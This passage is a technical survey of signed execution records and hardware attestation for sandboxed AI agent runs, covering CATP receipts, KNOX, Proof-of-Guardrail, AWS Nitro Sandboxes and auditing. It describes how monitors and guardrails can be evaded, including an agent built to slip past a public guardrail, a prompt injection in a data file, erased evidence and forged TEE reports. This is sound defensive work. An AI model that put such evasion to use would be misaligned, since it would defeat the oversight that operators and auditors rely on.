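*Enforcement Attestation Receipts for AI Inference Decisions* (Chueayen, 2026) points out that the signer chooses a record's timestamp, so a valid signature shows that the signer vouched for that time but not that it signed then. Outside evidence can narrow the range of possible times. A record containing a verifier's nonce can't be older than the nonce, and a record that someone else's log accepted at 09:15 must have existed by then.

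### Naming the isolation that was used

The record has to identify the boundary that the controller actually set up, not just state that the program ran in a sandbox. Osaurus' *Sandbox Internals* describes a product with two kinds of sandbox. One is a virtual machine with its own files, and the other is a restricted process on the Mac that limits where code can write but doesn't stop it from reading the host's files. St Paul (2026) offers a Ruby library in which the same `run` command can use gVisor, Firecracker, a hosted sandbox or a Docker container, so the calling program may look identical whichever one is used.

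Some formats are too coarse to show what kind of sandbox was used. *Signed Decision Receipts for Machine-to-Machine Access Control* (Farley, 2026) proposes an optional `sandbox_state` field with three values: enabled, disabled and unavailable. This would show that someone had turned the sandbox off, but "enabled" could mean anything from a few Landlock rules to a microVM.

The operator can also measure what the sandbox allows. ControlPlane's *Announcing the Sandbox Probe* introduces a tool that runs inside a sandbox and reports which of the machine's resources it can reach. A controller could run it in a separate cell with the same settings and add the report's hash to the record. Running it in the same cell after the generated code would be less reliable, because hostile code could have tampered with the tool.

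A second signature on the isolation field helps only if it comes from someone other than the first signer. Farley requires a relying party to get the second signer's key from outside the receipt and to have reason to believe that the first signer doesn't control that key. Otherwise, a controller could create a second key and use it to corroborate its own claim.

### Producing the record

The controller fills in the fields as the run proceeds:

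1. Before the run, it stores the nonce and copies the program and input to where the cell will read them. It hashes those copies, the image and the full profile.
2. As it applies the limits, it notes which ones the kernel or virtual machine monitor confirmed.
3. When the program stops, it notes the time and the reason.
4. After capture, it adds the hashes of the output and the stored files, and the last hash in the log.
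5. It writes the whole record in one canonical form.
6. It hashes the result and signs it.
7. It publishes the record, or just the hash.

The controller should collect each value at the time it uses that value. If the controller hashed the profile only at the end, and someone had edited the profile during the run, the record would identify limits that never applied. The controller should also write the early values to disk immediately so that a crash doesn't erase them.

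Canonical form involves more than sorting the field names and removing spaces. Chueayen's format deals with several other ways in which two programs can turn the same record into different bytes:

- If a field appears twice, one program may keep the first value and another the last. The format rejects such a record.
- A program can write the "ü" in a file name as the letter itself or as the code `\u00fc`. The format allows only the letter.
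- A program can write a memory limit as `512` or `512.0`. The format requires `512`.
- Programs write very large and very small numbers differently, so the issuer has to round them before signing.

The controller leaves out the signature field, which it can't fill in yet, and puts a fixed label in front of the canonical bytes:

```
message    = "execution-cell:run:v1" + canonical record
entry hash = SHA-256(message)
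signature  = sign(private key, message)
```

The label ties the signature to one purpose. Without it, someone might pass off a signature on one kind of entry as a signature on another. Several of the systems below use Ed25519, a common method that produces 64-byte signatures. The private key has to stay outside the cell, and keeping it in hardware protects it further.

Publishing the record makes it harder for the operator to replace it later. SCITT (Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust) is an architecture for logs that accept signed statements and return a signed proof of registration. The Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body, published it as RFC 9943 in June 2026. *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026) shows how to register records of agents' actions in such a log. Toraman also notes that registration alone doesn't guarantee that the log's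 operator shows everyone the same log. Someone has to monitor the log and check that each version extends the previous one.

### Recording the destruction

The simplest controller signs one record, after it has destroyed the cell. But if that controller crashes between capture and destruction, nobody has a signed account of the run at all. It is safer to sign the run entry as soon as the capture is finished, then sign a second entry after the destruction:

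```
entry:           destruction, format 1
run id:          r-20417
run entry hash:  b91c...
processes:       none left
credentials:     none issued
virtual disk:    deleted, key erased
retained:        a07c...
checked:         2026-12-01T09:14:09Z
status:          complete
signer:          controller-key-3
signature:       27d4...
```

The second entry refers to the first by its hash. The run identifier alone would not be enough, because a dishonest operator could write a new run entry with the same identifier and attach the old destruction entry to it. Chueayen's format similarly requires a receipt that names an earlier receipt to also include that receipt's hash.

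The "retained" line lists what the controller kept on purpose. AI Engineer asks for evidence of collection, teardown and retention to show what survives a run.

If part of the destruction fails, the controller should sign an entry that has the status "incomplete" and lists what is left. Once it has destroyed the rest, it can add a third entry that points to the second. It never edits an entry it has already signed.

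Linking the entries doesn't reveal an entry that the controller never wrote, so the run entry includes a deadline for the destruction entry. If no destruction entry exists by 09:24, the cell may still be running, the controller may have crashed, or someone may be withholding the entry. The verifier can't tell which, but has a reason to ask. Even a complete destruction entry shows only that the controller reported deleting the data, and doesn't prove the deletion.

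### Receipts copied from the original decision

*CATP* (Zhou, 2026) describes a system that produces signed receipts for individual actions by two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. Before an agent runs a command or edits a file, its software calls CATP, which converts the request to a common format and checks it against the user's policy. CATP gives permission only after writing the decision to disk with hashes of the policy and the converted action. If the write fails, it blocks the action.

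The user may ask for a receipt days later, after the policy file has changed. CATP therefore copies the policy hash from the original log entry and never recalculates it from the current file. Suppose the agent deleted a file on Monday, when the policy allowed it, and someone banned deletion on Tuesday. A receipt rebuilt from the policy file on Wednesday would make the deletion look like a violation. If deletion had instead been banned on Monday and allowed on Tuesday, the rebuilt receipt would hide a real violation.

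Zhou's evaluation consisted mostly of small tests on one Mac:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| 13 receipt checks, most with a deliberate fault | 8 correct at first, all 13 after a fix |
| 29 cases covering bad input, tampering, storage errors and simultaneous requests | all as expected |
| 8 commands and file edits in the real agents | the 4 permitted actions ran and the 4 forbidden ones did not |
| Time added to each action (median) | about 85 ms |
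| Time to issue a receipt (median) | about 184 ms |
| Time to verify a receipt (median) | about 174 ms |
| Size of a receipt | 977 bytes, plus a 978-byte log extract |

For the first row, Zhou used a test key to sign receipts that contradicted the log entry they referred to. The original verifier accepted five receipts with a different decision, tool, reason, matching rule or timestamp, because it checked the signature and the log extract but didn't compare those fields. An outsider without the key couldn't have made these receipts, but a faulty or dishonest signer could. A verifier of the sales record should therefore compare every field with the log and captured files where it can.

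One of the 29 expected results shows a weakness, because the local check still passed after Zhou deleted the newest log entries. In a separate test with 600 entries, someone holding a hash of the first 400 could detect the deletion when only 350 remained, but not when 550 did. The last log hash in the sales record makes it possible to detect the deletion of any entries up to the end of the run, as long as someone keeps the record away from the log.

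CATP can also lose information before it hashes anything. Zhou gave the part that handles Codex requests two versions of a print command, one with the single argument `a b` and one with the two arguments `a` and `b`. When run directly, they print "a b" and "ab". CATP joined the arguments with spaces, so both commands became the same text and got the same hash. This illustrates why a controller should hash the exact program it starts rather than a simplified description of it, though Zhou didn't show that anyone could exploit the problem in the current version of Codex.

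In the eight tests with real agents, a script chose the actions instead of an AI model. The tests show that the agents' software obeys a refusal, but not how useful an agent remains under CATP. The 85 milliseconds were in addition to the roughly 140 that CATP's command took with no policy to enforce. The delay would add up over thousands of short actions.

Zhou states that a receipt can't prove the host was honest. Someone who controls the host could log a refusal and run the command anyway. Even on an honest host, a receipt for a permitted action doesn't show that the action happened. In *The Witnessed Execution Protocol (WEXP)*, Sergeev and Ikher (2026) separate four kinds of claim: that someone observed an event, intended an action, invoked it or executed it. Evidence for one does not automatically support another. A CATP receipt is evidence of a decision, while the sales record is meant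 to support a claim about execution, so the controller has to watch the program run and record how it ended.

### Signed outputs and delegated work

*Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Liu and Yu, 2026) describes a record for tracing an output to the company whose system released it. The record includes identifiers for the agent and the company running it, creation and expiry times, a hash of the output, a nonce and a link to any parent record. It has no dedicated fields for the program, its input or the sandbox, so it covers less than the sales record.

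The software hosting the agent hashes the output and signs the record. The agent never holds the key or fills in the signed fields. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) explains the reason for this kind of separation: an agent that records itself can produce useful data, but it can't give a third party evidence that would hold up in a dispute.

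To check a record, the verifier looks up the company's key in its own list, checks the signature and expiry time, and hashes the output it received. It also rejects any record whose nonce it has seen before. The signer chooses the nonce, a random 128-bit value, so it helps catch duplicate submissions but doesn't show that a record is new. The records have no sequence numbers, so the verifier can't tell whether someone has reordered the outputs from a session.

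The link to a parent matters when one company's agent gives work to another's. Suppose company A asks company B to summarise its sales, and B's record names A's record as the parent. If only B signs, a thief with B's key can name any company as the parent. Liu and Yu therefore require A to sign the link too, which stops the thief unless A's key is also stolen. However, A has to be online when it hands over the work, and the delegation fails if A doesn't sign.

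Liu and Yu tested their verifier with 27,000 altered records and chains of records, and it accepted none. This is a good check for programming mistakes, but it doesn't show how the verifier would handle new attacks, because Liu and Yu wrote the list of alterations themselves. In a live test with a local AI model, all 30 tasks with both signatures passed verification. They averaged 813 milliseconds, compared with 771 for tasks without any evidence. But tasks with only B's signature averaged 826 milliseconds despite involving less work, so differences of this size are probably mostly noise.

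In a test on three Amazon servers, creating the evidence took 3.7 milliseconds on average and checking it took 5.0. These times exclude encrypted connections and a separate key-management service, both of which a real deployment would probably use.

### Existing formats

An operator doesn't have to invent a format. The closest match for the sales program may come from software builds, where a service also runs a program on some inputs to produce a file. An in-toto attestation is a signed statement about a file, which it identifies by its hash. SLSA provenance is a kind of in-toto statement that describes how a build service made the file. Most of the sales record fits into it:

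| Sales record | SLSA provenance |
|---|---|
| output | subject |
| program, image and input | resolved dependencies |
| profile | build parameters |
| run identifier and times | run metadata |
| controller | builder |
| log and other captures | by-products |
| nonce, exit reason, destruction | no standard field |

This works less well for an agent session, which may last for hours and change many things besides files.

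Two published IETF documents cover evidence about the environment. RFC 9334 describes RATS (Remote ATtestation procedureS), an architecture for producing and judging such evidence. RFC 9711 defines the Entity Attestation Token (EAT), a format for carrying it. According to *EAT-AI-Agents* (Messous, 2026), EAT defines no fields specific to AI. *Composing Application-Layer Action Evidence with Remote Attestation Procedures* (Sokolov, 2026) suggests treating a signed record of an agent's action as evidence alongside a hardware statement, so that one verifier can judge both. The record or its hash would go inside an EAT. The sales record could be carried the same way.

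Formats made for AI agents exist mainly as Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that anyone can submit to the IETF and that expire after six months unless the author updates them. Besides those already mentioned, *Attested Inference Receipt (AIR)* (Tsyrulnikov, 2026) covers single answers from a model running in a TEE. In *AI Agent Execution Profile of SCITT* (Emirdag, 2026), the agent's operator signs each record and an independent custodian runs the log. All the drafts below are individual proposals, so none is a standard.

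| Draft | What it covers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Farley | decisions to allow or refuse an agent's use of a tool | version 03, expires 2 March 2027 |
| Chueayen | decisions to allow or block a request to an AI model | version 02, expires 9 February 2027 |
| Toraman | single actions by an agent, with registration in a log | version 01, expires 16 February 2027 |
| Kühlewind and Birkholz | an overall architecture for auditing agents | version 01, expires 11 March 2027 |
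| Sergeev and Ikher | rules for judging which claims the evidence supports | version 01, expires 15 February 2027 |
| Sokolov | combining action records with hardware evidence | Sokolov's version 05 expires 19 February 2027 |
| Tsyrulnikov | single answers from a model in a TEE | version 01 expired 13 September 2026; a version 02 exists |
| Emirdag | agents' actions, with an independent custodian | version 00 expired 15 October 2026 |
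| Messous | AI-specific fields for EAT | the February version expired 27 August 2026 |

Sources use "receipt" and "AIR" differently. In SCITT, a "receipt" is the log's proof that it registered a statement, but Farley, Chueayen and Toraman use the word for the signed record itself. "AIR" is Tsyrulnikov's name for a receipt and Emirdag's abbreviation for "AgentInteractionRecord".

Changes to the drafts also affect old records. Toraman's version 01 leaves the hashes and signatures of earlier receipts intact, but its stricter rules reject some receipts that a version 00 verifier might have accepted. An operator who adopts one of these formats should therefore put the exact version in every record and keep a copy of the specification and a working verifier for as long as the records must last.

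## Evidence signed by hardware

The controller in the sales example signs its own records, and the operator controls it. A dishonest operator could therefore run the program without a sandbox and still issue a record that lists a microVM with all limits confirmed.

A TEE makes this harder because the processor or the cloud provider's hypervisor holds the signing key, and the operator doesn't. A hypervisor is the software that divides a physical machine into virtual ones.

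### From a measured start to a signed report

Suppose the operator runs the controller inside a TEE and the cell somewhere else. The evidence then comes about like this:

1. The operator loads the controller's software, and the TEE hashes it. The result is the measurement, `m`. The software doesn't calculate `m` itself, so a modified controller can't pass off the original's value as its own.
2. The TEE starts the controller and shields its memory from the rest of the machine.
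3. The controller carries out the run and calculates `d = H(input, output)`.
4. The controller hands `d` to the TEE, which signs a report containing both `m` and `d`.

Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*, describe three checks for the verifier.

| Check | What it rules out |
|---|---|
| The signature's certificate leads back to the chip maker or cloud provider | the operator wrote the report without a TEE |
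| `m` matches a value the verifier calculated from the public source code | a modified controller produced the report |
| `d` matches the hash of the files the verifier has | someone changed the input or output afterward |

The verifier needs both `m` and `d`. `m` shows that the right controller started, but not what it did. A modified controller could supply the hash of any files as `d`. The verifier can rely on `d` because `m` identifies the software that calculated it, and anyone can read that software's code to see how. If a bug in the code makes `d` wrong, the TEE will still sign it.

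For AI-generated code, `d` needs to cover the program as well as the input and output, because the model writes the program after the controller has loaded, so `m` doesn't cover it. The controller could set `d` to the hash of the whole run entry, which already includes the hashes of the program and profile.

The generated program must also be unable to request reports in the controller's name, or it could get a genuine signature on a false `d`. Separate virtual machines, as in Airlock, avoid this because each has its own measurement.

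### Proof-of-Guardrail

A guardrail is software that checks an AI system's answers or actions against safety rules. Someone using another company's agent online can't see whether the advertised guardrail is running. Jin and colleagues designed a way for the developer to prove that it is running without revealing the agent's private instructions.

The developer puts a public guardrail inside a public wrapper program and loads both into a TEE, so `m` covers them. The private agent loads afterward as a secret input. The wrapper handles all of the agent's inputs and outputs, including tool calls, and applies the guardrail. It then requests a report in which `d` is the hash of the user's message and the answer. The design also allows `d` to cover only the answer, but the developer could then present that answer as the reply to a different message.

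Jin and colleagues built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on AWS Nitro Enclaves, a TEE service in Amazon's cloud. They tried two guardrails. Llama Guard 3 classifies text as safe or unsafe, and Loki checks factual claims by searching the web.

| Step | Without a TEE | With a TEE | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 check | 421 ms | 547 ms | 30% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 2,050 ms | 2,828 ms | 38% |
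| Loki check | 15,964 ms | 20,408 ms | 28% |
| Writing the answer in that test | 1,930 ms | 2,408 ms | 25% |

The paper gives the average overhead as 34%, although the four increases in the table average 30%. The times varied a lot between answers, so these percentages are rough. Creating a report took another 98 milliseconds, and checking one took 5. The delay is acceptable in a chat, but it would noticeably slow down an agent that needs a report on every short command.

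The server cost $0.192 an hour, 18.5 times as much as the small server that could run the agent without a TEE. The enclave has to keep a whole Linux kernel and all its software in memory, so it needs a larger machine. An operator who already rents large machines would presumably pay a smaller premium.

To test the checks, Jin and colleagues changed a line of the guardrail in 10 trials, a byte of the report in 100 and the answer in another 100. The verifier detected every change. Hashes and signatures should detect such changes, so the result mainly shows that the implementation works.

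Jin and colleagues warn against treating their proof as a guarantee of safety. In their tests, Llama Guard 3 caught only 54% of unsafe content, so a harmful answer can come with a valid proof. A malicious developer can also study the public guardrail and design an agent that gets around it. Their example is a financial news agent that gives false advice and still presents a valid proof.

Jin and colleagues also warn that an agent that can run commands inside the enclave may be able to bypass the guardrail, because the TEE doesn't measure the agent. They suggest allowing only agents that consist of text prompts and can't execute anything. An agent that writes and runs programs would therefore need a separate cell for those programs.

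The proof also covers only what runs inside the enclave. The agent used an outside AI model, and the wrapper's code shows which service it called and how, but the verifier has to decide whether to trust that service.

### KNOX

Proof-of-Guardrail produces evidence about each answer, and *KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) also produces evidence about the steps that led to it. KNOX is designed for the "regulatory sandboxes" in the EU's AI Act, supervised settings for testing AI systems before release. Regulators there need evidence of what a system did, while the company wants to keep its model private.

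KNOX runs in a confidential virtual machine that uses Intel TDX, a set of processor features for this purpose. Its models run on an NVIDIA H100 graphics processor with similar protection. A run goes through four stages:

1. A planning model reads the user's request, before it has seen any outside material, and lists the expected tool calls in order, with their exact parameters.
2. KNOX adds the permitted system calls and files, the relevant regulations and the conditions for stopping. The result is a sandbox profile for this one request.
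3. A second model, the executor, does the work and proposes tool calls.
4. A monitor compares each proposal with the next call on the list and blocks anything different.

For the sales summary, the list would contain one call to read `sales.csv` and one to write `summary.json`. If a hidden instruction in `sales.csv` led the executor to propose sending an email, the monitor would block it and record the attempt.

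KNOX defines seven kinds of signed statement.

| Event | What the statement ties together |
|---|---|
| Making the policy | the request, the available permissions, the regulations, the stop conditions and the resulting policy |
| Using a model | the hash of the model's weights, its input and its output |
| Checking an action | the proposed action, the expected one, the rules and the decision |
| Judging an action under a regulation | the action, the regulation, the judging model and its answer |
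| Stopping | the cause and the position of the action that did not run |
| Handing work to sub-agents | the sub-tasks and the calls expected for each |
| Finishing the run | every step in order, and the key that signed the other statements |

The statement about the policy prevents an operator from substituting a looser policy later. The statement about stopping lets a verifier distinguish a run that ended early from one whose last steps someone removed, but KNOX can sign it only if the monitor is still running. If the virtual machine crashes or the host kills it, the evidence still in memory disappears. An operator who dislikes how a run is going can therefore erase much of the evidence, although the missing record may look suspicious.

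The steps form a hash chain, and one hardware signature at the end, which takes about 4 milliseconds, covers the whole chain. For the other statements, KNOX creates a key inside the virtual machine, has the hardware certify it, and signs with it in about 0.1 milliseconds. The controller in the sales example could do the same with `controller-key-3` and avoid needing a new hardware signature for every record.

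Duddu and colleagues tested KNOX on 400 cases involving 40 simulated services, such as Gmail and GitHub, with three executor models. The monitor's decisions about tool calls and stops were always correct, which is unsurprising because the monitor compares exact hashes and checks fixed limits.

The regulation check did less well, because it relies on a language model to interpret European and US privacy rules. It blocked every forbidden disclosure by two of the executors but only 81.8% of those by the third, and it allowed 90 to 96% of the permitted ones. The signed statement shows which model made the judgement, but the judgement can still be wrong.

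The monitor also can't see what a tool does internally. In a separate set of 100 cases, the monitor alone prevented 74% of the forbidden system calls. Adding seccomp and Landlock restrictions prevented all of them.

With every check turned on, KNOX added at most 0.42% to the running time. The percentage is low partly because the models took seconds or minutes to answer. It excludes the slowdown from running in a TEE, which Duddu and colleagues estimate at less than 7%, based on earlier benchmarks.

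The hardware report covers the policy that lists the permitted system calls, but doesn't directly show that the kernel installed the matching filters. Duddu and colleagues acknowledge this gap and suggest adding the installed filters to a register that TDX can update during a run. Elsewhere they write that verifiers can confirm offline that the kernel enforced a ban on network access, which seems too strong a claim until they close the gap.

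KNOX would also be too rigid for much ordinary work. A coding agent reads an error message and decides what to try next, so nobody can list its exact commands in advance. Duddu and colleagues accept that KNOX may block harmless actions, because a regulator can use the share of blocked actions as a test result. A developer who needs working software would probably be less willing to accept this.

### Attestable Audit

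All of this depends on the verifier knowing what `m` should be. If the controller is open source and its build always produces identical files, the verifier can build it and calculate `m`. If the controller is proprietary, the verifier has to trust the company's claim that a certain hash belongs to a well-behaved program.

Imamura (2026), in *Attestable Audit*, proposes a solution that keeps the code private. It uses two public programs, each running in its own TEE. The builder turns the private source code into the finished software and signs a report linking the two. The auditor runs tests on the same source code and signs a report of the results. The verifier then compares three pieces of evidence:

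```
running software:  m
builder's report:  source hash, build settings hash, measurement of the result
auditor's report:  source hash, build settings hash, audit settings, verdict
```

If `m` equals the measurement in the builder's report, and both reports have the same source and settings hashes, the running software came from the code that the auditor tested. The verifier checks this without seeing the code. The builder comes from earlier work by Hugenroth and colleagues, and Imamura adds the auditor and links it to the builder.

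The auditor could run anything from a simple bug scanner to a formal proof checker. It could also audit files other than source code. For example, the operator of an execution cell might use it to show that a private sandbox profile bans network access. But the hash of a short profile would need to include a secret random value to stop people from guessing the profile's settings.

Imamura's prototype is much smaller than the full design and doesn't include the builder. Inside an Intel SGX enclave, it checks a Python script's syntax and runs Bandit, a tool that looks for common security mistakes. The signed report contains a hash that covers the script's hash and the results. Imamura gives no timings. The prototype shows that an existing audit tool can run in a TEE and produce a report, but not how practical the whole chain would be.

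A company can also run many audits and present only the favourable ones. Imamura therefore recommends that the customer specify the audit settings in advance. Even an honest audit may cover only part of the code that runs. If the software loads a shared library when it starts, someone can replace the library without changing the audited file, so the verifier needs separate evidence about the library.

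### AWS Nitro Sandboxes

Proof-of-Guardrail, KNOX and Attestable Audit are research prototypes. *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Give AI Agents Hardware Isolation* (Cross, 2026) reports that AWS launched a commercial service, Nitro Sandboxes, on 9 November 2026. The service gives each Kubernetes pod (a group of containers running together) its own small virtual machine and kernel. It also works with AWS's container service and other software on AWS servers.

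The customer's server starts the sandboxes and supplies their processors and memory. *AWS Rolls Out Nitro Sandboxes to Give Containers Their Own VM* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) explains that the sandboxes run beside that server, not inside it, so the Nitro hypervisor separates them directly. AWS says this gives them nearly the same processor and memory speed as an ordinary server. The feature costs nothing beyond the price of the server.

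InfoQ's *AWS Nitro Sandboxes Put Each EKS Pod in its Own MicroVM* (2026) identifies the virtual machines as Firecracker microVMs and lists some restrictions. A sandbox can't use a graphics processor directly, and a server can run at most five sandboxes per virtual processor. On servers where each processor core runs two threads, customers get only half the computing power.

Customers choose between two modes with one line in the pod's settings. In `isolated-sandbox` mode, the sandbox protects the host from the code. In `confidential-sandbox` mode, it also protects the code and its data from the host's administrators, and the hypervisor can sign evidence of what the sandbox loaded.

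Cross's account of that evidence closely matches the documentation for Nitro Enclaves, an older AWS product, so the details are probably similar. An enclave is a virtual machine whose memory the parent server's users and kernel can't access, according to AWS's *Nitro Enclaves concepts*. It has no outside network connection or permanent storage. Its measurement consists of several hashes, which AWS's *Cryptographic attestation* lists:

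| Register | What AWS hashes |
|---|---|
| PCR0 | the enclave's image file |
| PCR1 | the Linux kernel and start-up files |
| PCR2 | the applications |
| PCR3 | the parent server's role, which determines its permissions |
| PCR4 | the parent server's identifier |
| PCR8 | the certificate that signed the image |

The verifier can choose which registers to check. Checking PCR0 ties the evidence to one exact image, so every update needs a new expected value. Checking PCR8 instead allows updates without a new value, but the verifier will also accept an old image with a known flaw if it was signed with the same certificate. An enclave started in debug mode reports register values of all zeros, which a verifier would miss if it checked only the signature.

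The signed document also includes its creation time, according to a copy of AWS's specification on Rust Digger. The hypervisor issues the document, so this time is better evidence than one the operator's own controller recorded.

AWS's Key Management Service (KMS) can use this evidence to decide whether to release a secret:

1. The enclave gets a signed document from the hypervisor, with its measurements and a public key.
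2. It sends the document to KMS and asks KMS to decrypt some data.
3. KMS checks that the document is genuine and that the measurements match the customer's rules.
4. KMS encrypts its answer with the public key from the document, as AWS explains, so that only the enclave can read it.

An attestation document may not cover AI-generated code, because the model may write a program long after the sandbox has loaded its image. Cross's claim that the document confirms the exact code running in a sandbox is therefore too strong for this case. The measurements would still match, so KMS would release the secret even if the sandbox was already running hostile code. It is safer to release secrets only to a separate sandbox that runs the controller.

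Cross is also inconsistent about networking, first describing sandboxes as having no outside network path, then warning that agents can still make unauthorised outgoing connections. An operator should assume that agents can make such connections, and restrict the network separately.

Whichever mode a customer chooses, AWS runs the hardware, writes the hypervisor and signs the evidence. The evidence can protect AWS's customers from each other, or a customer's users from a dishonest customer, but it can't protect any of them from AWS. *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* (Saidi) describes AWS's work to formally verify the Nitro hypervisor, which means proving mathematically how the software behaves. Such proofs can rule out some mistakes in the hypervisor, but customers still have to trust AWS to run the version it verified.

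### What happens after loading

A measurement describes software as it was when it loaded. If hostile input later exploits a bug and changes the controller's behavior in memory, `m` stays the same. The TEE keeps signing reports for the compromised controller, and those reports pass every check.

Some systems also measure files opened after start-up. Imamura describes a Linux feature called IMA, which hashes files as programs use them and adds each hash to a log protected by a register that the operating system can't rewrite. The log would reveal a replaced library or a script added after start-up. It would probably miss an attack that changes only memory, because no new file would appear in it.

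Measurements can also leave out parts of the software on purpose. AWS's NitroTPM feature provides similar evidence for whole servers. According to AWS's *NitroTPM Attestation Document contents*, the two registers that would normally cover the earliest start-up code hold constant values so that AWS can update this code safely. Customers therefore can't use those registers to detect changes to the code.

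This is another reason to keep the controller small and separate from the generated code.

### Physical attacks on TEEs

A TEE encrypts its memory, but the encrypted data still travels between the processor and the memory chips. The WireTap attack, presented in 2025, and the Battering RAM and TEE.fail attacks, presented in 2026, all use a device placed on that connection. Researchers used TEE.fail to extract the keys that current TEEs use to sign their reports. Imamura notes that the equipment cost less than $1,000.

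Someone with such a key can forge a report with any `m` and `d` without breaking into the controller, and the report will look genuine. Such forgery is more serious than leaking the data from one run, because it undermines the evidence.

Intel and AMD have responded that these products aren't designed to stop attacks requiring physical access. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks from KNOX's guarantees too, and write that the guarantees would apply once manufacturers add defences. They also don't claim to prevent side channels, such as the timing of an agent's work.

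The exclusion is reasonable for a company renting servers in a guarded data centre. It is much less reassuring when the operator owns the machine, because a dishonest operator then has the motive and the access. Imamura therefore recommends that a neutral party host the TEE, and suggests cloud providers, whose data centres are hard for outsiders to enter. The verifier would then rely on the provider's physical security as well as on the processor.

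When a manufacturer learns that a version of its TEE is unsafe, it can update the firmware and revoke its approval of the old version. Reports signed under that version then fail verification. For Attestable Audit, the company can rerun the audit on an updated machine and get a new report. An operator could likewise rerun the sales program if `sales.csv` still exists. Rerunning is less useful for an agent session, because a second run may not reproduce it.

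## Checking a run after its cell is gone

Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor wants to check the sales summary. The cell no longer exists, so the auditor works from what others kept: the run and destruction entries, the log, `sales.csv`, `summary.json`, the encrypted capture and, if the controller ran in a TEE, the hardware report.

The auditor also needs the controller's public key, the expected measurement and the approved profile, and must get them from a source other than the record. Otherwise a forger could supply a false record with a matching key. The data the auditor has to trust in advance can be small. Zhou's verifier for CATP receipts starts with only a 113-byte public key, though it also needs the receipt, the log extract and a copy of the action before it can check anything.

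### The checks in order

| Check | What a failure means | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Signer: `controller-key-3` has a certificate the auditor trusts, and both signatures are valid | someone changed an entry, or signed it with a key nobody vouches for | whether the entries are true, and whether a thief had the key |
| 2. Nonce: `91f3...` is the value the verifier issued for this run | the record may come from an earlier run | what happened after the controller signed |
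| 3. Measurement: the hardware report names the expected controller and contains the hash of this run entry | a different controller made the record, or the report belongs to another run | bugs in the controller, and attacks on it after it loaded |
| 4. Profile: `7c1e...` is the hash of an approved profile | the run had limits that nobody approved | whether those limits were sensible and took effect |
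| 5. Log: hashing every entry in order gives `5d70...` | someone changed, removed or reordered an entry | anything the controller never logged |
| 6. Files: the input, output and capture match `e6a9...`, `4be1...` and `a07c...` | these are not the files from the run | whether the figures are right |
| 7. Destruction: the second entry contains the run entry's hash, `b91c...`, and has the status "complete" | the cell may still exist, or the entry may belong to another run | copies that the controller didn't know about |

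A verifier checks the signature first because the later checks rely on values in the record. If the signature is invalid, a matching output hash is not evidence that the output is unchanged, because anyone who changed the record could have changed the hash too.

Other failures can have innocent causes. The profile hash will differ if the operator approved a new version and the auditor has the old one. The output hash will differ if someone opened `summary.json` in an editor that changed its line endings. The auditor still can't accept the file, but should look for an explanation before accusing anyone.

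Some evidence may be missing, which is different from evidence that fails a check. For example, if the controller didn't run in a TEE, the auditor has to skip the third check and rely more on the operator. In a similar situation, the verifier in *NovaFabric*, an open-source recorder for agent runs, can report a record as intact but not trusted (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026). This verdict suits a record whose hashes all match when there is no reason to trust the signer.

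It is best to choose the required checks before looking at the record, because afterward it is tempting to excuse a failed one. *Policy-Controlled Offline-Verifiable Accountability for Cross-Organization Agent Messaging* (Alshammari and Bahsi, 2026) describes a verifier that works this way for messages between companies' agents. A written policy lists the required checks, and the verifier accepts a message's evidence only if all of them succeed. The policy also limits what acceptance means. For instance, without a receipt signed by the receiver, acceptance doesn't show that the message arrived. With every check turned on, the prototype rejected all 17 faulty cases in its main test.

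Unlike the other checks, the nonce check requires a record of earlier nonces. *Cryptographically verifiable authorization for autonomous AI agents* (2026) points out that a verifier can check a proof without storing anything, but must keep a list of the nonces it has seen to catch a reused one. A later auditor wouldn't have that list, and would have to ask whoever issued `91f3...` whether it had been used before.

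### Old and stolen keys

By March 2027 the operator may have replaced `controller-key-3`. Verifiers such as Liu and Yu's reject revoked keys, which makes sense for new outputs but can be too strict for old records.

Suppose someone steals the signing key on 15 January 2027 and the operator revokes it the next day. An auditor who rejects everything the key signed will also reject a genuine record from 1 December. But if the auditor accepts everything dated before the theft, the thief can sign a false record and date it 1 December. To tell the two records apart, the auditor needs outside evidence of when a record was made, such as proof that a public log registered it in December.

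The operator therefore has to keep more than the record. Alshammari and Bahsi recommend keeping every old public key with its dates of validity, as well as records of when each revocation took effect and any known period of compromise. Their prototype doesn't check revocation automatically, so a reviewer would have to do that separately.

### Valid signatures and a wrong conclusion

In May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, a software project. All of them carried valid provenance, according to SLSA (2026), the project behind the provenance format.

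The attackers put code into a package cache that TanStack's real release process later used. When that process ran, the code took the process's signing identity from memory and used it to publish the packages. The provenance correctly named the build service, the source repository and the release procedure. A user who checked all three would have found the expected values and wrongly concluded that the package was what TanStack's developers meant to release.

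Some reports said that the packages had level 3 provenance, which requires the build service to isolate builds from one another and keep signing keys out of the builds' reach. The SLSA project replies that the service didn't meet those requirements, and that a service that met them would have stopped this attack. The project has an interest in saying so, but the two requirements match the two main steps of the attack.

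The same thing could happen to the sales record. If cells share a package cache, code in an earlier cell could replace a library with one that leaves some customers out of the totals. The controller would hash the tampered library as part of the image and sign the record. The record would pass all seven checks because it accurately describes the run, even though the run gave wrong figures.

Checking the exit reason could have exposed the TanStack attack, because both release runs that published the malicious packages ended in failure. An independent build from the same source could also have exposed it. The resulting files would have differed from the published ones, provided the build was reproducible and didn't use the poisoned cache.

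### The check that Veraison left out

A verifier can also skip a check without its users noticing. Project Veraison is an open-source reference verifier for hardware evidence that has a separate module, called a scheme, for each kind of hardware. *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* (Sokolov, August 2026) reported that two schemes never compared the nonce. Both handle evidence from a TPM (Trusted Platform Module), a security chip that stores measurements and signs reports of them.

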